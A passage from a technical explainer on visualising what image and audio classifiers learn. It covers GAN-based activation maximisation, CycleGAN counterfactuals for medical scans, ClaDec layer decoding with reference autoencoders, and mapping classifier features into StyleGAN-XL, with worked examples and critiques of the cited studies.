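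During the GAN's training, each number in the code came from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The probability $p(h)$ of any code $h$ is therefore known, and the search can include it:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a(G(h)) + \lambda \log p(h)\big).$$

For this distribution, $\log p(h)$ equals $-\|h\|^2/2$ plus a constant, so the new term penalises codes far from zero. DGN-AM also pulled its codes towards zero, but its normal distribution was only an assumption. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network (II)* (2018) had already used the same term to recover the code for a given image.

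### Probable codes and realistic sounds

The ideal term would be the log probability of the sound itself, which nobody can compute. Mishra and colleagues argue that with a well-trained generator, the probability of the code should be approximately proportional to it. But this requires the generator to stretch every part of the latent space by about the same amount. If no two codes give the same sound, the probability density of the generator's output is

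$$\log p(G(h)) = \log p(h) - \log v(h),$$

where $v(h)$ is the factor by which the generator enlarges a small region around $h$. Suppose two codes are equally probable, but $v$ is 10 for the first and 1 for the second. The generator spreads the sounds near the first code over a range ten times as large, so any particular sound there is ten times rarer. The term $\log p(h)$ ignores this and treats the two sounds as equally realistic.

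Even the exact formula would describe the generator's output rather than real music. A GAN can suffer from mode collapse, where it reproduces only some of the variety in its training data. *Regularising Inverse Problems with Generative Machine Learning Models* (2021) gives this as one reason the distribution used in training may be a poor guide to which codes produce acceptable outputs.

With long codes, a strong penalty on distance from zero would also pull the search into a region where the generator had practically no training. The most probable single code is all zeros, but random codes almost never come close to it. The squared length of a random 128-number code averages 128, so nearly all such codes lie about $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$ from zero. *PULSE* (2020), a method for sharpening low-resolution photographs, avoids this problem by searching only among codes at the typical distance.

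### Maximising the value before the sigmoid

The detector's output neuron turns its raw value $a$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $s(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. When Mishra and colleagues tried to maximise or minimise this probability, it reached 1 or 0 after a few steps and the search stalled. The gradient of the probability is $s(1-s)$ times the gradient of $a$, and this factor falls from 0.25 at $a = 0$ to about 0.0025 at $a = 6$. They therefore maximised or minimised $a$ instead.

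In this network, a higher raw value always means a higher probability, which is not true of a classifier with many classes. Both therefore rank sounds in the same order, and choosing between them affects only how well the search works.

### Choosing the settings automatically

Choosing settings by eye, as Nguyen and colleagues did for DGN-AM, is slow. Mishra and colleagues compared activations instead. For each combination of settings, they generated 50 examples from random starting codes. They also found the 50 excerpts in the detector's training data with the highest activations. The distance between the two sets is

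$$D = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + \sigma_r + \sigma_g - 2\sqrt{\sigma_r \sigma_g},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation, $\sigma$ is the variance, and $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated. If the means are 10 and 12 and the variances are 4 and 1, then

$$D = (10-12)^2 + 4 + 1 - 2\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 5.$$

The difference in means contributes 4 and the difference in spread contributes 1.

The reasoning is that activations far above those of real music are a sign of fooling examples, while low activations mean the search failed. If the activations vary too little, the examples may all be alike.

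They tried three learning rates (which set the size of each step), three values of $\lambda$ and three search lengths, making 27 combinations. They then examined spectrograms from the best, median and worst.

| Setting | Learning rate | $\lambda$ | Steps | $D$ | Spectrograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 1.654 | Realistic, close to the starting sound |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 500 | 35.880 | Slightly unrealistic |
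| Worst | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,557.733 | Almost empty, with activations up to 78 |

The best and worst settings have the same $\lambda$, so the penalty can't explain the difference between them. The penalty was also very small. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it is only 0.064 for a code of typical length, while the best setting raised the activation by about 4.5 to 6.5 in the four published examples. The short search probably did more to keep the sounds realistic. The optimiser changes each number in the code by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so 100 steps of 0.01 can change it by about 1, which is one standard deviation. The worst setting allowed a change of up to 100.

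The distance $D$ adapts a standard measure of GAN quality that compares many features of each image. Here it compares only one number per example, so meaningless noises with the right activations would get a distance of zero, the best possible score. The ranking matched what the researchers saw in three settings, which is a small test.

Using $D$ also changes the aim of the search, because it penalises examples that activate the neuron more than the strongest real ones do. It would penalise the settings that produced the synthesised goldfish, which activated CaffeNet's neuron far more than any photograph did. The selected examples therefore show realistic sounds that activate the neuron about as strongly as the best real excerpts do, and a different sound might activate it more.

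### What the sounds were like

With the best setting, the examples that raised the activation had more harmonic content, the regularly spaced frequencies typical of a voice. They had few drum hits and little energy below the range of the human voice. The examples that lowered the activation had stronger drum hits and more bass.

Both examples in each pair started from the same code and used the same generator. The generator may have supplied much of what they share, but the difference between them depends on whether the search raised or lowered the neuron's activation. This makes the comparison a useful control. Because the neuron's purpose was already known, the experiment tests the method more than it reveals anything new about the detector.

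In 2019, the researchers had only listened to the results informally. Mishra later ran an online study, reported in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Machine Listening* (2020), and analysed answers from 23 people. They heard five clips that maximised the neuron's activation and five that minimised it, mixed with real music and white noise. On average, about 18 of the 23 heard characteristics of singing in a maximised clip, compared with about 3 for a minimised clip. Most heard only instruments in the minimised clips.

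However, the listeners rated the clips "fairly unintelligible" on average, meaning they could recognise few of the sounds, and they agreed very little about which clips were clearer. Converting spectrograms to audio loses information, which may explain some of this. The listeners also chose from a list that mentioned singing, so we don't know how many would have recognised it unprompted.

### Changing a real scan

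A doctor using a classifier needs to know why it classified one patient's scan as malignant. A sound or image made from a random code doesn't explain individual decisions like this. Katzmann, Taubmann and colleagues therefore start from the scan and look for changes that would raise or lower the classifier's output (*Explaining Clinical Decision Support Systems in Medical Imaging using Cycle-Consistent Activation Maximization*, 2020).

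The earlier neuron with two pixels, $a = 3x_1 - x_2$, shows how this differs from looking for a preferred input. For the image $(0.2, 0.5)$, its activation is 0.1. The smallest change that raises the activation by 1 brightens the first pixel by 0.3 and darkens the second by 0.1, giving $(0.5, 0.4)$. The difference between the two images shows that the first pixel excites the neuron and the second inhibits it. The new image alone would be misleading, because both pixels are still bright. For such a simple neuron, the best change is the same whatever the starting image, but in a deep network it depends on that image, so an explanation of one scan may not apply to another.

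### The cycle constraint

Katzmann and colleagues adapted CycleGAN, in which two generators translate images in opposite directions. Their generators take a whole scan as input instead of a code. One, $G^+$, learns to raise the classifier's probability of malignancy, and the other, $G^-$, learns to lower it. Once trained, each can alter a new scan in a single pass, with no search.

Applying both generators in turn should restore the original scan $x$:

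$$G^-(G^+(x)) \approx x \quad\text{and}\quad G^+(G^-(x)) \approx x.$$

Without this constraint, $G^+$ could replace every lesion with the same malignant-looking one. With it, $G^+$ has to keep the details of the individual scan, because $G^-$ could not restore them otherwise. If $C$ is the classifier's probability of malignancy, the loss for $G^+$ is

$$L = L_{cycle}\big(x, G^-(G^+(x))\big) + L_{sim}\big(x, G^+(x)\big) + L_{real}\big(G^+(x)\big) + L_{class}\big(C(G^+(x)), 1\big).$$

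The first term enforces the cycle, and the second keeps the altered scan similar to the original. The third falls when a discriminator classifies patches of the altered scan as real. The fourth falls as the classifier's output approaches 1, or 0 in the loss for $G^-$. The generators never receive the true diagnoses, so the classifier alone determines which changes count as more malignant.

The similarity and class terms together reward the smallest change that alters the output. This change could be a faint pattern that means nothing to a doctor, and the cycle constraint wouldn't prevent it, since the other generator could learn to remove the pattern. The discriminator is the main safeguard against such patterns.

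To show which regions matter, the researchers compare how much each generator changed them:

$$R = |G^-(x) - x| - |G^+(x) - x|.$$

If $G^-$ changes a pixel by 0.4 and $G^+$ changes it by 0.1, then $R = 0.3$, which counts as evidence of malignancy. The reasoning is that a region needing a large change to look benign must already have looked malignant. But if both generators change a region by the same amount, $R$ is zero even though the region may be important. For example, one generator might roughen a lesion's edge while the other smooths it, a difference visible in the altered scans but not in the map.

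The changes can also include features that tend to occur together in the training scans. If large lesions usually have rough edges, a generator that enlarges a lesion may also roughen its edge so that the discriminator accepts the scan as real. The classifier may respond only to the size or only to the edge, which is the same problem as with the lawn mower and grass.

### Tests on scans and photographs

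The main data were 772 computed tomography (CT) images of lung lesions, a small set for training a GAN. Each image was 64 × 64 pixels. Radiologists had rated each lesion, and the researchers labelled those with a median rating above the midpoint as malignant, so the classifier learned to reproduce expert judgements. It classified 80.9% of the test images correctly. The researchers also used 780 breast ultrasound images and two pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

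The table gives the classifier's average output on the test images before and after each generator altered them.

| Images | Output measured | Original | After $G^-$ | After $G^+$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesions | Malignant | 0.470 | 0.289 | 0.820 |
| Breast ultrasound | Malignant | 0.656 | 0.337 | 0.871 |
| Cats and dogs | Cat | 0.504 | 0.152 | 0.920 |
| Trucks and cars | Truck | 0.491 | 0.179 | 0.863 |

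All the changes went in the intended direction and were statistically significant. These changes show that the generators affect the classifier on new images, but not that they do so through features a doctor would recognise. For lung lesions, $G^-$ was less effective than $G^+$, and an average of 0.289 means some altered scans kept a substantial probability of malignancy.

For the lung images, eight medical engineers compared the relevance maps with those from three existing methods, DeepSHAP, DeepTaylor and LRP, which trace a decision back through the network to the pixels. They scored the maps for 24 lesions on a scale from −4 to 4, without knowing which method had made each map.

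| Criterion | CycleGAN method | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Looks reasonable at a glance | 1.92 | −1.52 |
| Makes sense for the task | 1.76 | −1.54 |
| Image quality | 1.04 | −0.85 |

The new method's advantage was significant, except over DeepTaylor on image quality. On the ultrasound images, 11 raters again scored the new method highest, but its lead over DeepTaylor was not significant. On the photographs it came second. The advantage may therefore be greatest where training data are scarce and the older methods give noisy maps, although the image type and classifier also differed.

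Katzmann and colleagues acknowledge that eight raters is a small number and that the method needs a lot of computation. There is also no established way to tell when the GAN has trained long enough to give reliable explanations.

The scores measure how convincing the maps looked, which can differ from how accurately they describe the classifier. If a classifier relied on a scanner marking instead of the lesion, an accurate map would highlight the marking and probably get a low score for making sense. The study also left out images that the classifier misclassified, where a doctor would most need to find such a mistake.

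## Decoding a whole layer back into an image

The methods so far raise or lower the activation of one or two chosen neurons. Decoding a layer instead means trying to recover a particular image from the activations it caused, to find out what information about the image the layer kept.

### The average of all possible originals

Before they built the generator that DGN-AM uses, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of CaffeNet. Their only loss was the squared difference in pixels. For a list of activations $\Phi_0$, the output that minimises this loss is

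$$f(\Phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid \Phi(x) = \Phi_0\,],$$

the average of all natural images that cause these activations, with common images counting for more. Suppose red and blue balls are equally common and cause exactly the same activations in a layer. The decoder will then draw a purple ball. The same averaging blurs any edge whose exact position the activations leave open.

Images decoded from the convolutional layers looked much like the originals. Those from the last two fully connected layers were blurred but kept the right colours and rough object positions, even for fc8, which has only one number per class. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search for an image with matching activations had given sharper images for the higher layers, but with the wrong colours and positions. Their search can return any natural-looking image that causes nearly the same activations, whereas a decoder can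 learn from many examples which colours and positions go with small differences in the activations.

In one test, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple to green and to blue, and found that the decoder could recover the colour from fc8. Most of the information was in the low scores of classes the network had not chosen, and the five highest scores contributed little to the reconstruction.

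Decoders can also supply colours that the code doesn't contain. The researchers trained some decoders on HOG and SIFT, two older hand-designed image descriptions, computed from greyscale copies of the photographs. These decoders often coloured grass, trees and sky correctly, left some areas grey, and occasionally produced a wrong colour. They must have learned the usual colours from their training photographs. A green lawn in a decoded image is therefore only weak evidence that a layer encoded its colour, while the blue apple is stronger evidence because apples are hardly ever blue.

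For comparison, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the same networks as autoencoders, letting the weights of the CaffeNet half change too. This greatly reduced the error for the higher layers. They took the difference in error as an estimate of how much information about the image CaffeNet loses because it was trained to classify images, not reconstruct them.

### ClaDec and its reference autoencoder

Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, made this kind of comparison part of every explanation. Their method is called ClaDec, for "classifier-decoder", and works as follows:

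1. Train a classifier as usual and fix its weights.
2. Choose a layer $L$ and compute its activations $L(X)$ for each training image $X$.
3. Train a decoder to reconstruct $X$ from $L(X)$.
4. Build a second encoder and decoder with the same architecture, and train both together to reconstruct $X$. This is the reference autoencoder.
5. For the image to be explained, compare the original $X$, the ClaDec reconstruction $\hat{X}_E$ and the reference reconstruction $\hat{X}_R$.

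The reference is necessary because a reconstruction can lose detail for reasons unrelated to what the classifier learned. The layer may have too few neurons to encode a texture, or the decoder may be too small to reproduce it. The reference has the same limits, but its encoder can learn to keep whatever helps reconstruction. If a stripe is missing from both reconstructions, we can't attribute the loss to the classifier. If only the ClaDec reconstruction lacks it, the classifier's training is the likely reason, because the same architecture was able to keep the stripe in the reference.

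When the researchers decoded handbags from the last layer, both reconstructions lost the fine textures. The reference kept the bags' shades of grey, while ClaDec changed them and made the shapes more typical of handbags. Schneider and Vlachos concluded that the classifier doesn't use precise shades of grey to recognise a handbag.

The ClaDec paper claims to be the first to notice that such distortions can mislead, and says that work on activation maximisation had ignored the problem. It overlooks the control experiments of 2016, in which Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on altered photographs to address the same concern. The new element in ClaDec is a reference for each image.

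### A linear example

Suppose an image consists of two independent numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with mean zero and variances of 9 and 1. The layer we want to decode has a single neuron, so it can pass on only one number.

The reference autoencoder minimises its average squared error by keeping $x_1$, which varies more than $x_2$, and replacing $x_2$ with its average, zero. Its output is therefore $(x_1, 0)$, and its average squared error is the variance of $x_2$, which is 1.

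If a classifier's task depends only on $x_2$, its neuron keeps $x_2$, the decoder fills in zero for $x_1$, and the output is $(0, x_2)$. The average error is 9. For the image $(4, 1)$, the reference gives $(4, 0)$ and ClaDec gives $(0, 1)$.

ClaDec's average error is nine times as large, but its reconstruction shows which number the classifier uses. The reference kept $x_1$ with one neuron, so the classifier lost $x_1$ because it kept something else. In Schneider and Vlachos's more general version of this argument, the reference keeps the direction in which the data vary most, and the classifier keeps the direction most useful for its task.

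A layer that allows good reconstructions hasn't necessarily learned anything useful. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022), an extended journal version of an earlier paper, reports that reconstructions were better before the classifier was trained. With random weights, the reconstruction loss was 5.4. It rose to 6.4 after one pass through the training data and was still 6.1 after 64 passes, while the reference loss stayed at about 3.3. Random weights combine the pixels without favouring any feature, and a decoder can undo much of this. Training makes the classifier discard information that doesn't help to separate the classes.

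### Results on pictures of clothing

The main dataset was Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. The researchers measured how closely each reconstruction matched the original, then trained new classifiers on the reconstructions. If ClaDec's images preserve what the original classifier uses, a new classifier should learn the task better from them than from the reference's images, even though the reference's are closer to the originals.

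The table gives the conference paper's results. Layers count backwards from the output, so layer −1 is the last, with one neuron per class.

| Layer | Reconstruction loss, ClaDec | Reconstruction loss, reference | New classifier's accuracy, ClaDec | New classifier's accuracy, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 28.6 | 8.48 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| −3 | 4.56 | 3.63 | 0.877 | 0.863 |
| −5 | 1.93 | 1.87 | 0.878 | 0.875 |

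At the last layer, ClaDec's images were much less accurate than the reference's but more useful for classification, as in the linear example. At layer −5, the two methods gave almost the same results, so by that point the classifier had discarded little that the reference kept.

The advantage at the last layer did not hold up in the journal version, which used deeper networks and trained the classifiers differently. New classifiers did slightly worse on ClaDec's images than on the reference's, with 90.5% against 91.7% for a VGG network and 91.6% against 92.2% for a ResNet. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the ResNet's figures were 38.9% against 50.8%. ClaDec kept its lead on handwritten digits, and it was usually ahead at earlier layers on all three sets of images.

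Even where ClaDec does better, the test gives little evidence about individual features. The last layer contains the classifier's decision, so a decoder could produce one standard image for each class. A new classifier could then learn to predict the decision from these images, whether or not the handles and sleeves in them had influenced the original classifier.

Misclassified images show more about how a decision develops. The classifier misclassified one sandal as another kind of shoe. In the sandal's reconstructions, the gaps between the straps had disappeared by layer −3, and it looked like a sneaker, while the reference's reconstruction still looked like a sandal. In another case, short sleeves appeared on a handbag, making it look like a T-shirt.

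In one CIFAR-100 example, the original photograph shows a Black girl. In the reconstructions, her hair takes on a more common style at layer −3, her skin becomes lighter at layer −2, and the last image shows a white woman. Schneider and Vlachos interpret this as the classifier failing to use less common features. But a decoder produces the average of the images that fit the activations, so when the activations no longer specify hair or skin colour, it produces whatever was most common in its training data. The reconstructions suggest where the information was lost, but they don't show that the classifier represents the girl as white.

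### Adding the classifier's loss

Because a decoder trained only to reconstruct may reveal more about ordinary images than about the classifier, Schneider and Vlachos added a second term to its loss:

$$\text{Loss}(X) = (1-\alpha)\sum_i (X_i - \hat{X}_{E,i})^2 + \alpha\,\text{Loss}\big(C(\hat{X}_E), Y\big).$$

The first term compares the reconstruction with the original, pixel by pixel. The second passes the reconstruction through the whole classifier $C$ and penalises it if $C$ doesn't assign it to the correct class $Y$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, from only the pixel comparison at $\alpha = 0$ to only the classification at $\alpha = 1$.

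The table of results in the conference paper labels $\alpha$ the other way round. It gives the largest reconstruction loss for $\alpha = 0$, where the formula would give the smallest. The journal version prints the same measurements with labels that agree with the formula:

| $\alpha$ | Reconstruction loss | New classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 0.882 |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 0.901 |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 0.903 |
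| 1 | 285.5 | 0.903 |

As $\alpha$ increased, handbag handles increasingly resembled a single standard handle. At $\alpha = 1$, the images were unrecognisable, although the classifier assigned them to the correct classes with almost no loss. They were much like the fooling images that an unrestricted pixel search produces.

Schneider and Vlachos take the higher accuracy as a sign that images with a larger $\alpha$ are more faithful to the classifier. But the second term rewards images that are easy to classify, so a new classifier should do better on them. The term also uses the true class, not the class the classifier predicted. For a misclassified sandal, it pushes the decoder towards an image that the classifier would get right, which could hide the mistake the explanation should reveal.

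### Decoding some of the neurons

In the journal version, the researchers also trained decoders on subsets of the last convolutional layer's neurons. Using fewer neurons gave blurrier, less detailed images, but a fraction of the layer was often enough for a fairly good likeness because many neurons' activations are correlated.

With about 2% of the neurons, the decoder produced recognisable images for classes that some of the chosen neurons responded to strongly, though the images within each class looked much alike. For other classes, it drew faint overlays, such as a sneaker on top of a pair of trousers, because the activations fitted both. With a single neuron, one could only guess the class.

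Dosovitskiy and Brox took a decoder trained on a whole layer, activated one neuron and set all the others to zero. For neurons in fc8, the result looked like an average of all the images in that neuron's class. No photograph is likely to cause such a pattern of activations, so the decoder had to extrapolate. A new decoder trained on just the one neuron avoids this problem, but its output is still an average over every image that gives the neuron that activation. Activation maximisation doesn't average, so it can give a much sharper picture.

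### Comparison with Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is a widely used method that makes a heatmap of the regions of an image that contributed to a classification. It combines a layer's activations with their gradients and enlarges the result to the size of the image. To compare it with ClaDec, Schneider and Vlachos covered part of each image with a grey square in one of 16 positions. For Grad-CAM, the relevance of a square was the sum of the heatmap values inside it. For ClaDec, it was the amount by which covering the square changed the reconstruction there:

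$$R(O) = \sum_{i \in O} \big\|\hat{X}^{occ}_{E,i} - \hat{X}_{E,i}\big\|^2,$$

where $O$ is the set of covered pixels and $\hat{X}^{occ}_E$ is the reconstruction of the partly covered image.

They then measured the classifier's accuracy with the least relevant square covered and again with the most relevant one covered. A larger difference means the method better identifies what the classifier relies on. The table gives this difference in percentage points for each method's best layer of the three tested.

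| Images | Network | ClaDec | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | VGG | 23.4 | 8.9 |
| Handwritten digits | ResNet | 32.9 | 28.6 |
| Clothing | VGG | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Clothing | ResNet | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR photographs | VGG | 12.2 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR photographs | ResNet | 14.3 | 15.2 |

ClaDec did better in five of the six cases. Comparing the methods at the same layer can be unfair to Grad-CAM. The last layer of the VGG network has no spatial positions, so Grad-CAM gives every square the same relevance and the difference is always zero.

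ClaDec has the opposite weakness. Early layers preserve nearly everything, so the reconstruction changes most where the grey square differs most from the part of the image it covers. In an image of a dark mouse on a white background, the background scored as the most relevant area.

### A study with non-experts

Schneider and Vlachos recruited 59 participants online to find out whether the reconstructions make sense to people without training; 49 of them did not know what deep learning is. Each participant saw five Fashion-MNIST pictures beside their ClaDec reconstructions from the second-to-last VGG layer, and described in their own words what the AI had kept and lost.

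Participants mentioned the overall shape in 66% of the 295 answers, usually as something the AI had kept. They mentioned specific features such as a zip in 40%, colour or shade of grey in 29%, pattern or texture in 24%, and logos or brand names in 15%. The researchers judged only about 2% of the answers to be wrong. In a few cases, participants could recognise the object in the reconstruction but not in the original.

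The instructions mentioned shape, texture and shades of grey as examples, which probably made those answers more common. The researchers also didn't show participants the reference reconstructions, to keep the task simple, and chose a setting where the reference closely resembled the original. The study shows that people can describe the differences between two pictures, but it didn't test whether they could separate the classifier's effects from the decoder's, which is the purpose of the three-image comparison.

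### Errors the reference can miss

Longo and colleagues recommend this kind of reference in their manifesto. They worry that when a synthesised image looks distorted, nobody can tell whether the network learned the distortion or the synthesis added it. They expect diffusion models to reduce such artefacts, but not necessarily eliminate them. They argue that if the reference closely resembles the original, the distortions from synthesis are probably minor. They also admit that comparing three images is tedious for non-experts, and that the idea is hard to apply beyond autoencoders. Activation maximisation, for instance, has no original image to reconstruct.

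Even for decoders, comparing a reconstruction with the reference doesn't always reveal which features the classifier used. In the linear example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8 instead of being independent. The classifier still uses only $x_2$, but the decoder can now estimate $x_1$ as $2.4x_2$, which reduces the error from 9 to 3.24. A rough version of $x_1$ therefore appears in the reconstruction. The reference also reconstructs $x_1$, so comparing the images doesn't show that the classifier ignored it.

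The decoder can also lose something that the classifier uses. The neuron from the earlier example computes $a = 3x_1 - x_2$. If the two pixels are independent and each has a variance of 1, the best estimate of $x_2$ from the activation is $-a/10$. Its mean squared error is 0.9, hardly better than the 1 we would get by guessing the average. The second pixel would seem almost lost, although it inhibits the neuron. A shade of grey missing from the decoded image therefore doesn't prove that the classifier ignored it, because the layer may have combined it with other features.

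The reference's encoder and decoder are also trained together, so its code suits its decoder. But the classifier's activations may contain a detail in a form that the same decoder can't extract. Training a larger decoder would help check for this, since any extra detail it consistently recovered on new images must have been predictable from the activations.

### Decoders for recent vision encoders

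The quality of a reconstruction can depend heavily on the method used to produce it. *Readout Representation* (2025) tried to reconstruct images from CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, by adjusting an untrained image-generating network until its output caused the right activations. It reports that the results were unstable and often a single flat colour. CLIP's activations are good enough to recognise objects, so they must contain more information than these reconstructions show.

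Trained decoders allow a fairer comparison between encoders. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared SigLIP with SigLIP2. The two have the same architecture, but SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and predict hidden parts of images. The researchers trained decoders of the same design for both on 115,000 photographs, and SigLIP2 gave significantly better reconstructions at all four image sizes.

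Using the same decoder design and training photographs for both encoders partly serves the purpose of a reference autoencoder. The encoders themselves were still trained on different data, since SigLIP learned from English text and SigLIP2 from text in many languages. The decoders also received activation vectors scaled to the same length, so they could not recover any detail an encoder had stored in the lengths.

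Allakhverdov and colleagues also tested whether they could edit an image through its activations. They used 1,024 photographs and copies with red and blue swapped to estimate a rotation-like change to the activations that would have the same effect as the swap. When they applied this change to the activations of new images and decoded the result, they got almost the same pictures as when they swapped the colours in the photographs themselves and decoded those. The decoder had not trained on colour-swapped images, so this is good evidence that the colours came from the encoder's activations.

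Reconstruction from frozen encoders has improved mainly because researchers want to use them to generate images. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) found that decoders for frozen encoders such as DINOv2 could match or surpass SD-VAE, an autoencoder built for reconstruction. However, DINOv2's code for a 256 × 256 image has 196,608 numbers and SD-VAE's has 4,096, so the result doesn't show that DINOv2 discards very little. ClaDec's reference avoids such a mismatch by using the same architecture. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) obtained better reconstructions by combining several of an encoder's last layers, so a detail missing from the final layer may still be present in a slightly earlier one.

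All these decoders produce one image for each set of activations. A diffusion model can produce many sharp images instead of blurring the possibilities together. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) used one to decode the last activations that still have a spatial layout in three ImageNet classifiers. Because the diffusion model fills in plausible detail everywhere, it is harder to tell which details the activations leave undetermined.

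They checked the images by passing them back through the classifier. ResNet50 gave 63% of the decoded images the same top class as the original. But when they gave the diffusion model only a description of the class, ResNet50 put 68% of the resulting images in the intended class, so a matching class is poor evidence that the details are right. Comparing the activations is a stricter test. The median similarity was 0.40 for ResNet50, 0.57 for SwinV2 and 0.61 for ConvNeXt, where 1 means that two activation vectors point in the same direction.

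Neukirch and colleagues attribute the lower figure for ResNet50 mainly to how it represents images. Without a reference, it's hard to rule out that the decoder works less well with ResNet50's activations.

They also used pairs of images to study individual concepts, which they define as sets of directions in the activations. For photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, they reduced one concept to 25% of its strength and decoded the activations before and after the change. They started the diffusion model from the same random noise both times, which removes much of the variation it would otherwise add. Depending on the concept, the two images differed in the sky, the bird's head and breast, or the branches. Strengthening a concept worked less well, possibly because it produced larger activations than any in the decoder's training data.

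## Mapping a classifier's features into StyleGAN-XL

Decoding a layer usually requires training a new decoder for it. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, avoided this by training only a small network to link a pretrained classifier to a pretrained GAN. They studied the classifier's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. In ResNet-50, their main target network, this layer has 2,048 units.

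Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) trained the GAN, StyleGAN-XL, to generate images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its mapping network combines 64 random numbers with a description of the class to make a style code, $w$, of 512 numbers. Its synthesis network then turns the style code into an image, so the code determines the class as well as details such as a dog's pose and fur.

### Training the link

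The training data come from the GAN itself:

1. Generate 5,000 images for each of several classes, all of which the classifier labels correctly, and keep their style codes.
2. Run each image through the classifier and record its activations, $r$, in the penultimate layer.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the style code from the activations:

$$\tilde{w} = A r + b.$$

For ResNet-50, $A$ has 512 × 2,048 weights, or about a million, and least squares finds their best values directly. Training StyleGAN-XL took far longer. Sauer and colleagues put the training time at 400 days on a single V100 graphics processor for images 512 pixels wide. Once trained, it generates an image 256 pixels wide in 0.07 seconds on the same processor, according to the *Supplementary Material for StyleGAN-XL* by Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger. The 25,000 images for a link covering five classes would take about half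 an hour. A researcher can therefore link a new classifier with little computation if a GAN for similar images already exists.

To test the link, Wehrheim and colleagues generated new images and passed each one through the classifier. The link converted the resulting activations into a style code, and the GAN generated a second image from that code. The second image closely resembled the first. The researchers describe the average squared error of the style codes as close to zero, and it was significantly smaller than for randomly selected images. Comparing the images directly gave consistent results. Part of the advantage over random images may come from getting the class right.

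### Why a linear map might be enough

A linear map can work well only if the classifier and the GAN organise images in similar ways. Wehrheim and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they repeatedly picked five ImageNet classes at random and had an algorithm sort the images into five groups, using either the classifier's activations or the GAN's style codes. The groups matched the true classes about equally well in both cases. Second, they measured how similar each pair of images was in each space, and the two sets of similarities were highly correlated.

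Both results could mostly reflect differences between classes. If both spaces place pugs close together and far from toucans, the similarities will correlate even if the spaces arrange the pugs differently. The comparisons are weaker evidence about details such as ear length, which the method is meant to reveal.

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube provide better evidence in their *Supplementary Material*, where they directly compare linear regression with two non-linear links, each with one hidden layer. The non-linear links did no better for ResNet-50, AlexNet or IP-IRM (a network designed to keep different features separate), but they did better for DenseNet-201. The linear map is therefore a good approximation for some classifiers, but not for all.

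The match may also be partly due to how Sauer and colleagues trained the GAN. Its class embeddings started as average features from an ImageNet classifier. Its discriminators used image features from two pretrained networks, and the generator was also trained to produce images that another classifier could recognise. Adding this classifier raised the Inception score from 56.7 to 86.2. So although the GAN's weights stay fixed while the link is trained, other classifiers had already influenced what its style codes represent.

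### Changing one unit

Wehrheim and colleagues start from a generated image and ask how it would change if one unit's activation were different:

1. Run the image through the classifier and record all 2,048 activations.
2. Change the chosen unit's activation in small steps between the lowest and highest values observed for it, leaving the other 2,047 as they were.
3. Use the link to turn each altered list of activations into a style code.
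4. Generate an image from each style code and compare the images in order.

No weights change and, unlike in DGN-AM, there is no search by gradient. Because the link is linear, raising unit $i$ by an amount $\delta$ always changes the style code by

$$\Delta \tilde{w} = \delta A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the column of $A$ for that unit. The starting image makes no difference to this shift, although the same shift can look different in different images.

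Some of the resulting sequences are easy to describe. Among four kinds of fungi, changing one unit altered the size of the cap in three and its colour in the fourth, the stinkhorn. The researchers also linked classifiers of gender and ethnicity to a version of StyleGAN-XL trained on faces, and changing single units altered facial features related to those categories. For birds, the changes were much subtler.

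Wehrheim and colleagues take the agreement between classes as a sign that a unit represents the same feature in each. But the linear link makes this agreement likely, because it applies the same shift to every style code. If that shift enlarges the cap of one mushroom, it will probably enlarge the caps of others too, provided the GAN's latent space is well organised.

### Measuring 2,048 units

Nobody can look through sequences for thousands of units and many starting images, so the researchers automated the comparison in two ways.

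The first uses PUMP, an existing program, to find matching points in two images. It then removes any overall shift, rotation or change of size, matches the points again, and draws arrows showing what still moved. The overall movement can also be informative. For example, changing unit 278 tended to move the whole object down and to the right.

The second divides each image into named parts, which for dogs are the nose, snout, eyes, ears, tongue, head, body, legs and tail. The researchers labelled these parts by hand in only five images per class, then trained a small network to find them from the GAN's internal activations. The network also worked on similar breeds it had not been trained on, and most of its errors were at the edges of the parts. For each part, the program measures area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle, giving 45 numbers per image.

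To find out whether a unit affects one part or many, Wehrheim and colleagues calculate a sparsity score. If $x$ lists the changes in $k$ measurements, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sqrt{k} - \|x\|_1 / \|x\|_2}{\sqrt{k} - 1},$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the changes and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Take the areas of the nine parts, so $k = 9$. If only the ears change, the ratio is 1 and the score is 1. If all nine areas change equally, the ratio is 3 and the score is 0. Three equal changes give a score of about 0.63.

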